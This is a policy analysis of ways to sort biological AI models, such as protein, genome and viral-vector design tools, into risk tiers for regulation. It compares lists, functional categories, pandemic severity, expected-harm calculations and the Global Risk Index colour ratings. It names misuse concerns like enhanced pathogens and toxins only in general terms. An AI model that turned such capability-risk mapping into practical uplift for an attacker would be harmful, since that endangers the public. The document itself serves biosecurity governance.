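A list of agents can cover only dangers that officials already know about. A biological design tool might generate a harmful protein that resembles no listed toxin, or a combination of traits that no natural pathogen has. Pannu and colleagues warn that lists can also create false confidence, because people stop looking for dangers that are not on them. They would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms, for law enforcement and for export controls, where officials need to identify a physical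 item.

Lists also change slowly. The law requires a review of the select agent list every two years (Federal Register, 2024), but changes can take years. CDC proposed listing the SARS virus in 2009, six years after the outbreak ended, and listed it in 2012. The changes that took effect in January 2025, which removed five agents and moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, followed proposals in 2020 and 2024 (HHS and USDA, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*).

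Some of that time goes into useful scrutiny. All ten comments on the 2009 SARS proposal opposed it, and some warned that the cost and paperwork would stop experts from doing important work. In 2024, after public comment and further deliberation, HHS dropped a plan to remove the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1. A regulator that skipped consultation could act faster but would probably make more mistakes.

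Descriptions of effects go out of date much more slowly than lists of agents. Most of the Fink report's seven categories are still in American policy 22 years later, and the government plans to review the 2026 policy every four years or sooner. Tests and thresholds for AI models would need updating far more often, so it would make sense to put the broad capabilities in a law or formal policy and let a technical body revise the tests and thresholds. Developers would need notice of each change, and the first tests would have to be ready before any duty took effect. Otherwise developers would be in the same position as the DNA companies.

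A detailed list of AI capabilities could also help an attacker. The select agent list reveals little, since anthrax and smallpox are well known to be dangerous. A public table showing which models scored highest on a dangerous task would be more useful to an attacker choosing a tool. Some companies have kept their biosecurity tests private for this reason, and Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system through which developers and governments could share the tests.

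Keeping a test secret also has drawbacks, because developers cannot prepare for it and outsiders cannot check whether it is fair. A regulator could publish the categories, the type of test and the consequences of crossing a threshold, while keeping sensitive test material and individual models' scores confidential. Each developer would still need to see its own results and be able to challenge them.

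### Export controls and model weights

The US Commerce Control List, which sets out items that may need an export licence, includes some biological software and technology but does not clearly designate AI weights or general protein design software. This finding comes from *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents that might apply to AI models for protein engineering. The review found no enforceable duty in either country that applies to a protein design before someone starts to make the protein. The team did this work at a hackathon and did not have its legal conclusions independently checked. The findings are good evidence that the list has no obvious entry for these models, but a court or regulator might still apply a general entry to an unusual one.

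The Commerce Department briefly moved to control the weights of general-purpose AI models. In January 2025 it published a rule covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Very few biological models would have come close to that threshold. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests looking closely at biological models above 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the rule's threshold.

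Even a control-list entry specific to biological models would leave a large gap, because American export rules generally do not apply to software and technology that anyone may obtain freely. A company that might need a licence to send a model's weights privately to one foreign laboratory could avoid that requirement by publishing them. For export controls to work on the most dangerous models, governments would also have to restrict public release.

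## Sorting models by what they do

Sorting models by capability requires a test and a threshold for each capability, and few of either exist for biological AI models. Sorting them by function is easier because developers usually know what a model is for before they train it. But two models with the same function can differ greatly in how much they would help someone cause harm, so function is only a rough guide to a model's tier.

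### Eight categories

In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe sorted biological AI models into eight categories for their Global Risk Index. Carter and Butchello use the same categories in NTI's framework and list misuse scenarios for each. The table describes those scenarios in general terms and adds a typical legitimate use for each category.

| Category | Legitimate use | Misuse concern |
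|---|---|---|
| Viral vector design | Adapting harmless viruses to carry gene therapy into cells | Making a harmful virus more dangerous or more stable |
| Protein engineering | Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target | More harmful toxins, or proteins that enhance a pathogen |
| Small biomolecule design | Finding a drug molecule that binds tightly to a protein | New toxic molecules, or molecules that strengthen a pathogen's effects |
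| Genetic modification and genome design | Planning DNA changes for research or treatment | Enhanced pathogens, or pathogens that are harder to detect |
| Pathogen property prediction | Predicting how easily a virus spreads or resists drugs | Finding traits that make a pathogen more virulent, more resistant or able to infect new hosts |
| Host–pathogen interaction | Learning how a pathogen infects cells, to find treatments | Finding interactions that could make a pathogen more harmful |
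| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Predicting immune responses and designing vaccines | Finding new ways to interfere with immunity, or to make a pathogen more stable |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Planning experiments and running them with robots | Producing harmful agents more efficiently and with less expertise |

The scenarios overlap a good deal. Making a harmful agent more stable, for example, appears under four categories: viral vectors, protein engineering, genome design and immune system modelling. A single category can also cover harms of very different sizes. Someone might misuse a protein engineering model to design a toxin, which harms only the people exposed to it, or to improve a virus that spreads from person to person.

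### Coarser and finer schemes

NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024) used only three groups: foundation models (large general models, including language models), biodesign tools and automated science. It separated them because they sometimes need different safety research. For example, developers were already testing language models for harmful outputs, while built-in safeguards for biodesign tools were still mostly an idea. Three groups may be enough for planning research, but most of the eight categories would fall under biodesign tools.

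Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, adapted the eight categories into nine for a database of 1,196 models. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* merges pathogen property prediction and host–pathogen interaction into one category. It replaces experimental design and automation with two categories, one for research agents that can operate biological tools and one for agents that review literature and plan. It also adds a general-purpose category, which holds about 13% of the models. Protein engineering and small biomolecule design together account for around half. These shares are approximate because a language model labelled most of the entries and nobody checked them in full.

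In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues list ten capabilities and give each a tier. They also name a control point, the place where someone could apply a safeguard.

| Capability | Misuse concern | Control point | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | Modifying hazardous traits | Laboratory authorisation and screening | High |
| Gene-sequence modification | Evading checks on DNA orders | Screening DNA orders by function | High |
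| Automated laboratory experiments | Carrying out hazardous procedures autonomously | Human authorisation, restricted software access and logs | High |
| Protein function alteration | Evading checks on DNA orders | Screening by function and similarity | High |
| Biorisk prediction | Turning a safety tool into a way to find hazardous designs | Tiered access | Moderate to high |
| Protein design or structure | Generating new functions | Screening the model's outputs | Moderate |
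| Genetic circuit design | Engineering harmful cell functions | Review at the design stage | Moderate |
| Drug screening | Listing toxic molecules | Controls on how people use the results | Moderate |
| Data analysis | Exposing private data | Data governance | Low |
| Library screening | Gradual departure from rules and ethical norms | Compliance review | Low |

The tiers reflect what a capability allows, how accessible it is, and how bad the consequences could be. Chan and colleagues give their highest ratings mainly to capabilities that bypass existing safeguards or reduce human oversight. This is why modifying gene sequences, which scientists do to make cells produce more of a protein, ranks above designing a new protein. Automated experiments rank high because the risk grows with the system's autonomy, even if no single step is sophisticated.

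Context can raise a rating. Protein design, for example, is rated higher when the user can order synthetic DNA, when the user is an insider who can bypass an institution's checks, or when software carries out the experiments.

Some of the lower ratings are harder to use. Data analysis is rated low because the concern is privacy, but the same label could describe software that analyses what makes a virus deadly. The table has no row for predicting how a virus spreads or escapes immunity, although the eight-category scheme covers both. The developer of such a model might label it biorisk prediction, which starts near the top of the scale, or data analysis, which starts at the bottom.

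### Using a category as a first guess

A regulator could give each category a default tier that applies until someone assesses the model. Under Chan and colleagues' ratings, a new protein design model would start at moderate, and software that runs laboratory experiments would start at high. An assessor would then look for reasons to move the model to a different tier.

Carter and Butchello suggest something similar for developers who cannot get a full expert assessment. The developer finds the model's category, reads the misuse scenarios for that category, and sets a risk level by judging how much the individual model could help bring them about. Three features may then justify a higher level: training or validation on new laboratory data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across a wide range of organisms. Laboratory evidence that the new designs work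 adds to the concern.

Starting from categories makes it feasible to cover the whole field. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) found 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 that might have leading capabilities and assessed only 57, about one in twenty of the total. Setting a default tier also requires no dangerous experiments, and it can be done before training, when the developer can still choose different data or plan to offer the model through an API.

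A model's function is also a good guide to the kind of safeguard it needs, even when it is a poor guide to how strict that safeguard should be. A protein designed on a computer does nothing until someone makes it, so DNA suppliers have a chance to catch a harmful order. With an automated laboratory, the natural safeguard is for a person to approve the work before the robots start. Chan and colleagues call the control points the operational core of their table, and the pairing of functions with control points remains useful even where the assigned tier is debatable.

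The index scored its 57 tools individually rather than grading them by category. It included them partly to cover different tasks within each category.

### Where the first guess fails

The protein engineering category includes models with different levels of risk. According to Manlangit and colleagues, it has more items needing immediate action than any other category in the index. Yet Epoch AI's definition also includes models that only predict or analyse proteins, such as the interaction predictors that Carter and Butchello place at their lowest risk level. Chan and colleagues put protein design in their moderate tier and alteration of protein function in their high tier. No single default suits the whole category, and a wrong one would affect hundreds of models because the category is so large.

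A model's category also gives little indication of how advanced it is. Chan and colleagues distinguish a series of achievements: predicting structure or function, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, generating a gene, producing a whole genome, constructing a viable organism, and finally generating an organism with hazardous properties. A genome design tool might suggest one small edit or write a complete genome. Researchers have used genome models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses are still far from human pathogens, which would also need traits such as efficient replication in people and transmission between them. Even a model built to predict dangerous traits poses little risk if its predictions are no better than chance.

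General models cause a different problem, because they belong to several categories at once. Epoch AI records both a model's best-fit category and every other category it could reasonably belong to. Let *K*(*x*) be the full set of categories for model *x*, and let *d*(*k*) be the default tier for category *k*. A cautious regulator could set

*T*(*x*) = max *d*(*k*), for all *k* in *K*(*x*),

which means giving the model the highest default among its categories. That would catch a dangerous model filed under a harmless heading, but it would also push most general models towards the top tier, including models that do many things badly.

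Carter and Butchello reach a more moderate result. Their example of a low-risk model, one step above very low, is a large biological model that works across many domains of life but has no laboratory validation. They rate a much narrower model as medium risk. It designs variants of a common gene therapy virus that can evade existing immunity, and it probably would not work for other viruses. They rank the narrow model higher because it has one worrying capability, even though they count generality as a reason for concern.

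Using only the best-fit category can also leave important models out. When Manlangit and colleagues counted protein engineering models in Epoch AI's database, they missed ESM-2 and ESM-3, two influential protein models, because the database classed them as general-purpose. A regulator searching the same way would have overlooked ESM-2, even though 58 of the 253 fine-tuned models in the database build on it. Those 58 models can have quite different functions from ESM-2, so each may need to be categorized separately.

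Developers could also take advantage of the labels. The same model might accurately be described as a vaccine design tool or as a predictor of which viruses escape immunity. If vaccine design tools had a lower default risk tier, few developers would choose the other label. A regulator could reduce this problem by classifying models according to their inputs and outputs instead of their stated purpose, since almost every developer has a legitimate purpose.

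Tools can also become more dangerous in combination. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, warns that language-model agents and biological tools may together have capabilities that testing each separately would miss. RAND has begun testing whether such agents can choose and operate the right tools. Zakaria also cautions that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries.

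### When a model needs its own assessment

A model's function is enough for triage when the same duties would apply to nearly every model with that function. A program that checks the quality of laboratory data probably needs no individual review unless it has an unusual feature. The Frontier Model Forum similarly sets aside many tools for benign classification, interpretation and quality control, and concentrates on tools that contribute to biological design, engineering or experimental planning.

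A model needs its own assessment when its category leaves open whether the developer may publish the weights. That would usually include:

- models built or trained to predict or change the traits of pathogens or toxins
- models with laboratory evidence that their unusual designs work
- general models that span several categories
- systems that can operate other biological tools or laboratory equipment

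Most other models could keep their default tier, provided that someone checks how often the defaults are wrong. A regulator could do this by fully assessing a small random sample of low-tier models each year. If several turned out to be dangerous, their category would need a higher default tier or a narrower definition.

An individual assessment has to cover more than the model's function. Carter and Butchello would bring in people who know how weapons development works and where it usually gets stuck, what other resources an attacker might combine with the model, and what different kinds of attackers can do. The Frontier Model Forum would also consider how mature and accessible the tool is.

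Assessors cannot always find out what a model can do by testing it. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that using a tool to design a new virus and then testing its virulence would probably be too dangerous and too costly. The paper suggests regular reviews of published evidence as a first step. These are safer, but they miss abilities that nobody has reported.

RAND plans to automate part of the triage. Its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a system in which a language model would read technical descriptions and help decide which tools experts should review first. Developers would also have a calculator for estimating their own model's risk, though RAND says the result would not certify that the model is safe. Expert review will probably remain the bottleneck, since 15 of the 57 tools the index team scored still warranted case-by-case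 follow-up.

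## Severity of harm as the main measure

Pannu and colleagues recommend that assessors, who may have time to examine only a few models closely, test first for capabilities that could enable a pandemic. They make this recommendation in a 2024 preprint and in the revised version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, which *PLOS Computational Biology* published in 2025. A scheme that followed this advice would grade a model mainly by the severity of the harm it could contribute to.

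### Pandemics first

Because nobody can test a model for every possible misuse, Pannu and colleagues distinguish between harms that spread and harms that don't. A toxin harms only the people exposed to it, but there may be little chance of stopping a large outbreak of a contagious disease. Strict containment measures also hurt people who never catch the disease.

Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory managers usually pay more attention to small accidents than to catastrophic ones, because the small ones happen often. They think the scale of a pandemic justifies reversing that order for AI models.

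Pannu and colleagues argue in their preprint that high-consequence risks should come first. A model poses such a risk if it would "substantially simplify, accelerate or enable" biological work capable of causing a new human pandemic, a similar event among animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. The user's intent doesn't matter, so a model that made a catastrophic laboratory accident more likely would also count. They reject the narrower question of whether a tool helps with "bioweapons planning" because they find it ambiguous and hard to apply beyond language models, for example to protein design models, which can't plan.

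Under this definition, a model would belong in the top tier if it would contribute substantially to harm that could spread widely. Its size and stated purpose would not matter, nor would the particular pathogen. A model that helped only with toxins would go in a lower tier, however good it was at that.

Pannu and colleagues do not set out the lower tiers, but they list measures that developers or governments could take once a model crosses a threshold, including API-only access and a government review of risks and benefits. They want developers to disclose these requirements before training begins, partly to reassure the public that developers won't release models that pose serious biological risks.

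This priority comes from the 2024 US research policy, which gave its closest oversight to pandemic-related work (Category 2). Temple University's *DURC Experimental Outcomes of Concern* gives the example of a pathogen that spreads so much more easily than the natural strain that it could move "widely and uncontrollably" through the human population.

The July 2026 replacement has no such category and covers pandemic-capable work under the broader heading of dangerous gain-of-function research, so reviewers have to decide which consequences are serious enough. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework with defined criteria for that decision. An AI scheme with a pandemic tier would also need its own definition, since the tier could no longer be based on the 2024 category.

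### Worst case and expected harm

Severity is only part of risk. Risk analysts usually describe a risk by its scenario (what could happen), its probability and its consequence. For scenario *i*, let *h*ᵢ be the number of deaths it would cause and let *a*ᵢ be the amount by which a model raises its yearly probability. If the model changes only the probabilities, the expected harm it adds each year is

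*E* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ.

A model's worst case, *W*, is the largest *h*ᵢ among the scenarios that the model makes more likely by any amount. Ranking models by *E* and by *W* can give opposite results, as this table shows with hypothetical numbers for two imaginary tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Pandemic | Local poisoning |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 20 |
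| Added probability per year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20 |
| Added expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 1 |

Tool A's worst case is far more severe than Tool B's, but Tool B adds ten times as much expected harm. If Tool A instead added one chance in a million, its expected harm would rise to 10 deaths a year, and it would rank first on both measures. The two tools tie on expected harm when Tool A adds one chance in 10 million. A regulator could not determine by testing an AI model whether Tool A is above or below that level.

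Assessors have good reason to give severity more weight, because they can often tell whether a harm would spread from person to person even when they have no idea how likely an attack is. Pannu and colleagues cite a 2006 National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology.

But a pure worst-case ranking is too broad, because it ignores how much the model contributes. A virology textbook probably makes a pandemic very slightly more likely, and a large share of biological AI models probably do too, so all of them would end up in the top tier. The word "substantially" in Pannu and colleagues' definition prevents this, since it sets a minimum for *a*ᵢ as well as for *h*ᵢ. Tool A would probably fail that condition. But someone still has to decide what counts as substantial, which brings back some of the guesswork about probability.

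GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an explicit estimate of harm. It assumes that AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. On those assumptions, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which the paper values at roughly $100 billion.

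Dividing 12,000 deaths by the added 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the true average were a tenth of that, the expected harm would be a tenth as large too, even if AI helped attackers just as much. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and reached similar middle estimates, though all their forecasts were very uncertain. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers had little more data than the author.

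The exercise is useful mainly because it turns a test result into an estimate of harm. If a trial found that AI helped fewer people than assumed, anyone could change that number and redo the calculation. The scenario is closer to the help a language model might give than to the output of a protein design model, so a regulator would need a different chain of assumptions for most biological AI models.

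### Few cases to learn from

Pandemics are rare, and there is no record of pandemics caused by AI models from which to calculate an average. Forecasts of natural outbreaks have a similar problem. SpillOver is a public tool that ranks animal viruses by the risk that they will infect people and spread. Budeski and Lipsitch (2024) noted in *Focusing Viral Risk Ranking Tool on Prediction* that some of its risk factors depend on knowing that a virus has already jumped to humans or spread among them. A tool that uses such facts will seem good at identifying viruses that have already infected people, but those facts aren't available for a new virus.

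Budeski and Lipsitch removed eight of the 31 risk factors because they relied on hindsight, then ranked the viruses again. They measured accuracy with a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. The original tool had scored 0.94, and the score fell without those eight factors. Someone who builds a severity scale for AI models from past outbreaks could make the same mistake, and would have no AI-caused pandemics to test the scale against.

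Severity also depends on how people respond. According to a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security report on pandemic pathogens, early decisions about vaccines and resources can prevent much of the damage from an outbreak, while bad decisions or a simultaneous disaster can make it far worse. The same pathogen could therefore get different scores in two countries, or in the same country ten years apart. Anyone scoring severity has to at least state what response they assume.

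Safe tests can supply only part of the missing evidence. Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which substitute a harmless task for a dangerous one. A proxy test might show that a model can change a certain kind of trait, but it would reveal much less about how many people an altered pathogen would kill.

Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) treat this ignorance as a reason for more caution. In *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, they point out that a disease can cause outbreaks in some populations when each case infects only slightly more than one other person on average. In the last four influenza pandemics, the estimated average was below two. They conclude that any engineered increase in transmissibility deserves concern, because even a modest one could be enough to cause outbreaks and nobody can predict its effects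 well.

The worst case may also be more severe than anything in history. A pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly can spread less, so evolution tends to favour milder strains. Pannu and colleagues argue that a designer wouldn't face the same limits. They add that current genome models learn from natural genomes, so using one without further direction should be like picking a natural pathogen at random. The risk of a pathogen worse than any natural one therefore depends on abilities that future models may or may not have.

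This evidence supports caution about pathogens that spread, but assessors can't use it to rank one such pathogen above another. They need much less data to judge whether harm could spread widely than to score its severity out of 100. Evidence this limited probably justifies only two or three broad bands of severity.

### When the catastrophe decides every score

Expected-harm scores can also make a model's rank depend almost entirely on a guess about a tiny probability. The pandemic in the table kills 500,000 times as many people as the poisoning, so if a model has any plausible link to a pandemic, that term will usually outweigh everything else in *E*. An assessor who wanted such a model in the top tier could put it there by raising the estimated probability tenfold.

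Many scoring systems reduce this problem by using short scales. Suppose an assessor scores severity and probability from 1 to 5 and adds the two. Tool A might get 5 for severity and 1 for probability, and Tool B might get 2 and 4, so both total 6. The pandemic no longer dominates, but only because its severity score is three points higher than the poisoning's, even though the harm is 500,000 times worse.

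Points can preserve the real proportions if each one stands for a tenfold change. Ten million deaths is then 7 points and one chance in 100 million is −8, so Tool A totals −1. Tool B gets about 1.3 for 20 deaths and −1.3 for one chance in 20, for a total of 0. Adding points on this scale is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so Tool B again comes out ten times worse. However, Tool A's total still depends on a probability that nobody knows.

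It may be better to report likelihood and severity separately. Experts use CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* to assess how likely a flu virus circulating in animals is to start spreading steadily among people, and how serious the effects on public health would be if it did. Readers can then see which of the two makes a virus rank high.

An AI scheme could grade the severity of the harm separately from how much the model contributes to it. Only a model with high grades on both would enter the top tier, so a huge death toll could not make up for a negligible contribution. Assessors would still disagree about the contribution, but everyone could see where they disagreed.

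### Serious harms that do not spread

Putting pandemics first could lead assessors to neglect deaths from other causes. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, but it is in Tier 1 of the US select agent list. Officials evidently thought that an attack could be severe enough to justify that listing without contagion. A model that helped someone make a non-contagious agent more dangerous might face hardly any checks under a scheme with a single tier for pandemics and light requirements for everything else.

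AI may also contribute more easily to harms that don't spread. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), designing a transmissible agent with current models is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. A transmissible agent has to do many things at once, including replicating and moving between hosts. Assessors who looked only at pandemics might spend years testing for an ability that models lack and overlook their ability to help design toxic molecules.

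Pannu and colleagues have a partial reply. They prioritize pandemics but want assessors to examine every capability on their list, which includes more harmful toxins as well as traits that help a pathogen spread. They also expect progress in the different capabilities to be somewhat correlated, although nobody has established how closely. If they are right, tests for pandemic-related abilities would flag some of the models that could help with smaller harms, but would still miss a model that designs only toxins.

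The reply works well for deciding what to test first, when assessors have few tests and little time, but less well for deciding what developers must do, because a developer could reasonably read a low tier as permission to publish. A scheme could avoid this by reserving the tier just below the top for severe harms that don't spread, and requiring checks on users in that tier too. That would keep the focus on pandemics without treating a mass poisoning as minor.

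### How much current models add

If the top tier requires a substantial contribution to a pandemic, it matters whether any existing model could make one. In late 2024 there was a strong case that none could. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review first released as a preprint in December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models might give an attacker information and help with planning, and whether biological tools might help design something new and dangerous. They found that the research on both was young, often speculative and limited in its methods, and that the available studies did not show an immediate risk from the models of the time. They called for more rigorous ways of studying future models.

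The National Academies similarly concluded in a 2025 report that no available AI tool could design a new working virus from scratch, because scientists lacked both the understanding and the data to train one. The Academies were especially doubtful that AI could design biological agents capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic.

Later in 2025, researchers reported the experiment that used genome models to produce 16 working viruses. These were bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria (here *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium), and such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The experiment showed that a model can write a virus's complete genome and that some of those genomes work, which makes the broadest version of the National Academies' claim hard to defend.

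The study did not show that AI can design a human pathogen, since it tested none of the traits a virus needs to replicate in people and spread between them. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* adds that the developers of Evo 2, one of the models used, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Evo 2 did poorly on proteins from viruses that infect people. That is reassuring about Evo 2, but the weakness comes at least partly from the missing data, so a model trained on different data might do better.

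Reactions to the result vary. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls it a "powerful warning sign" while noting that the viruses infect only bacteria. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI already helps moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but cannot invent an entirely new one or replace the supplies needed to make it. One of the article's examples is a company that used AI to redesign the coat of a harmless gene therapy virus. The new version delivered DNA to 94% of neurons in the brains of specially bred mice. The work took months, and manufacturing and animal testing were probably the most expensive steps.

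Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents built on language models can carry out the first steps of using biological tools, which could make the tools accessible to people with less expertise, including attackers. They did not establish that the agents can produce good designs, and they recommend testing that next.

Sceptics often reply that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. One of its cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult technical work, but it is weaker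 evidence about viruses because explosives do not have to stay alive or reproduce.

Peppin and colleagues' conclusion therefore needs some revision, mostly because working AI-designed viruses now exist and AI agents have begun to operate the design tools. There is still no evidence that any model could design a new human pathogen. For now, a top tier based on severity would probably contain few models, most likely those that help change how existing human viruses spread or escape immunity.

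## The Global Risk Index: scoring tools red, amber or green

The Global Risk Index grades existing biological AI tools individually. Webster and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published it in September 2025. It rates 57 advanced tools red, amber or green, based on how much each could help someone cause harm and how easily people could obtain and use it. A rating indicates how urgently experts should examine the tool more closely, but places no duty on the developer.

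### From 1,131 tools to 57

Zakaria, who presented the index at a webinar in January 2026, divides the method into six steps. The team defined eight categories of tool, searched for tools in each, and drew up a shortlist. It then surveyed the field as a whole, assessed individual tools, and combined the results into a composite score.

A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The literature search alone would have missed more than a fifth of them. Manlangit and colleagues found similar gaps when they looked for protein engineering models in two Epoch AI databases. The specialised database included three later members of the RFdiffusion family, but the general one had only the original. Neither database included ProteinMPNN, another influential protein design program. A regulator who relied on a single registry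 would leave models like these ungraded.

Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107 rather than 1,131. Both counts span 76 countries, and neither comes with an explanation of the difference. The 24 extra tools might be late additions, or duplicates removed from one version of the list. The larger figure is easier to trust because its three parts add up to it. The choice matters little because the difference is about 2% and doesn't affect the ratings of the 57 tools.

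The team shortlisted 367 of the 1,131 tools because they might have frontier capabilities, meaning capabilities among the most advanced of their kind. It then chose what Zakaria calls a "minimal set" of 57, aiming for a mix of tasks within each category, a mix of tool types and architectures, and a range of misuse-relevant capabilities.

Choosing tools for variety let a small team look at many kinds of danger, but one finalist may represent several similar tools. If ten laboratories had built close equivalents of a red tool, the index might include only one of them, so the number of red ratings does not show how many dangerous tools are in circulation.

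### Two judgements and three colours

Assessors judged each finalist's misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability. RAND's example of a worrying capability is predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Maturity is roughly how ready a tool is for reliable use, and availability is how easily an outsider can obtain it. Anyone can download an open-weight tool, for instance, whereas Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use its protein design model AlphaProteo, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

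The composite score puts each tool in one of three groups.

| Colour | Follow-up | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| Green | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The 23% red rate applies only to the 57 tools the team scored. The team picked them from a shortlist of 367 that looked state of the art, and the rest of the 1,131 biological AI tools are probably less capable on average. Applying the 23% to all 1,131 would give about 258 red tools, but the assessments establish only that at least 13 are red, or 1.1%. Even if every red tool had made the shortlist, the true number could be anywhere from 13 to 323, because the other 310 shortlisted tools were not scored. The 23% might not hold for the shortlist either, since the team chose the 57 for variety and not at random.

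Another widely repeated figure is that 61.5% of the red tools, or eight of 13, were fully open source. If assessors had rated one of those eight amber and a closed tool red in its place, the share would have been 54%.

The figure also doesn't show that dangerous tools are more likely to be open. Availability counts towards the composite score, so under most scoring rules an open tool needs less capability than a closed one to be rated red. The red group would then contain extra open tools even if openness and capability were unrelated, and Chan and colleagues report that the analysis found no correlation between them. They add that 47 of the 57 finalists (82.5%) had at least one open-source component. That is a looser test than being fully open, so this percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure.

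The eight open tools matter despite the small sample, because their developers can't check who uses them and other safeguards are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards.

### How the combining rule changes the colour

RAND's web summary of the index gives the number of tools in each colour, but not the scales or the rule for combining the two judgements. The rule matters because changing it alone can change a tool's colour, as a hypothetical scheme shows.

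Suppose assessors score each tool from 1 to 5 on capability (*c*) and on availability (*a*), which also covers maturity. They could add the two scores, multiply them or take the higher one. To make the comparison fair, the cut-offs below give a tool with equal scores the same rating under all three rules. A tool with two 3s just reaches amber, and a tool with two 4s just reaches red.

| Rule | Amber starts at | Red starts at |
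|---|---|---|
| Add: *c* + *a* | 6 | 8 |
| Multiply: *c* × *a* | 9 | 16 |
| Take the higher: max(*c*, *a*) | 3 | 4 |

The rules disagree as soon as the two scores differ by much.

| Hypothetical tool | *c* | *a* | Add | Multiply | Take the higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: powerful, but the developer keeps it private | 5 | 1 | 6, amber | 5, green | 5, red |
| B: nearly harmless and free to download | 1 | 5 | 6, amber | 5, green | 5, red |
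| C: powerful and partly available | 5 | 3 | 8, red | 15, amber | 5, red |
| D: fairly powerful and fairly available | 4 | 4 | 8, red | 16, red | 4, red |

Tool A can be any of the three colours, although nobody has changed their mind about what it does or who can get it. The pattern is general. For any two positive scores,

√(*c* × *a*) ≤ (*c* + *a*)/2 ≤ max(*c*, *a*).

With matched cut-offs, multiplying the two scores therefore never gives a more serious colour than adding them, and adding never gives a more serious colour than taking the higher score. Of the 25 possible pairs of scores, multiplying makes four red, adding six, and taking the higher score 16. Real tools would not be spread evenly over the 25 pairs, but the share of red tools in any index of this kind depends on the rule for combining scores as well as on the tools.

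Multiplying the scores has the best rationale, since a tool does little harm if it can't do anything dangerous or if no attacker can obtain it. But it makes Tool A green, even though Tool A could become widely available overnight if its developer published it or a thief copied the weights. Taking the higher score catches Tool A, but experts then have to investigate Tool B, which is nearly harmless. Adding the scores makes both tools amber, although Tool A needs good security and Tool B needs no action.

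Multiplying the scores can also make the ranking depend on how assessors number the grades. With the five grades numbered from 1 to 5, Tool A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and ranks above a tool that scores 2 × 2 = 4. If the same grades were numbered from 0 to 4, Tool A would score 4 × 0 = 0 and rank below the other tool, which would score 1 × 1 = 1. Adding the scores avoids this problem, but it assumes that a step up in capability counts exactly as much as a step up in availability.

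Assessors could avoid the arithmetic by using a lookup table that assigns a colour to each pair of scores in advance. They could, for example, make the least capable tools green regardless of availability and the most capable at least amber. Tool A would then be amber, Tool B green and Tool C perhaps red. People would still argue about the entries, but over combinations of danger and access rather than the side effects of a formula.

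Publishing both scores next to the colour would also help, because policymakers can't tell from the colour alone which safeguards a red tool needs. If a developer keeps a capable tool private, its weights need protection. Once a tool is public, most of the remaining options are other measures, such as screening DNA orders. Some people would go further and leave availability out of the grade entirely.

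### Scoring from descriptions

Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools, in which experts deliberately try to get harmful results from a system. Since these tests had not yet been done, the colours appear to rest on expert judgement of published descriptions. This was a sensible way to start because it let the team compare 57 tools from 24 countries without running dangerous experiments, and it narrowed the list for slower tests.

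Published descriptions can make a tool look more or less capable than it is. A tool with thorough published laboratory results will look more mature and capable than an equally good tool with few published results. Papers can also overstate what a tool does, because researchers like to show their best results. If red ratings ever led to legal duties, some developers would have a reason to publish less about how well their tools work.

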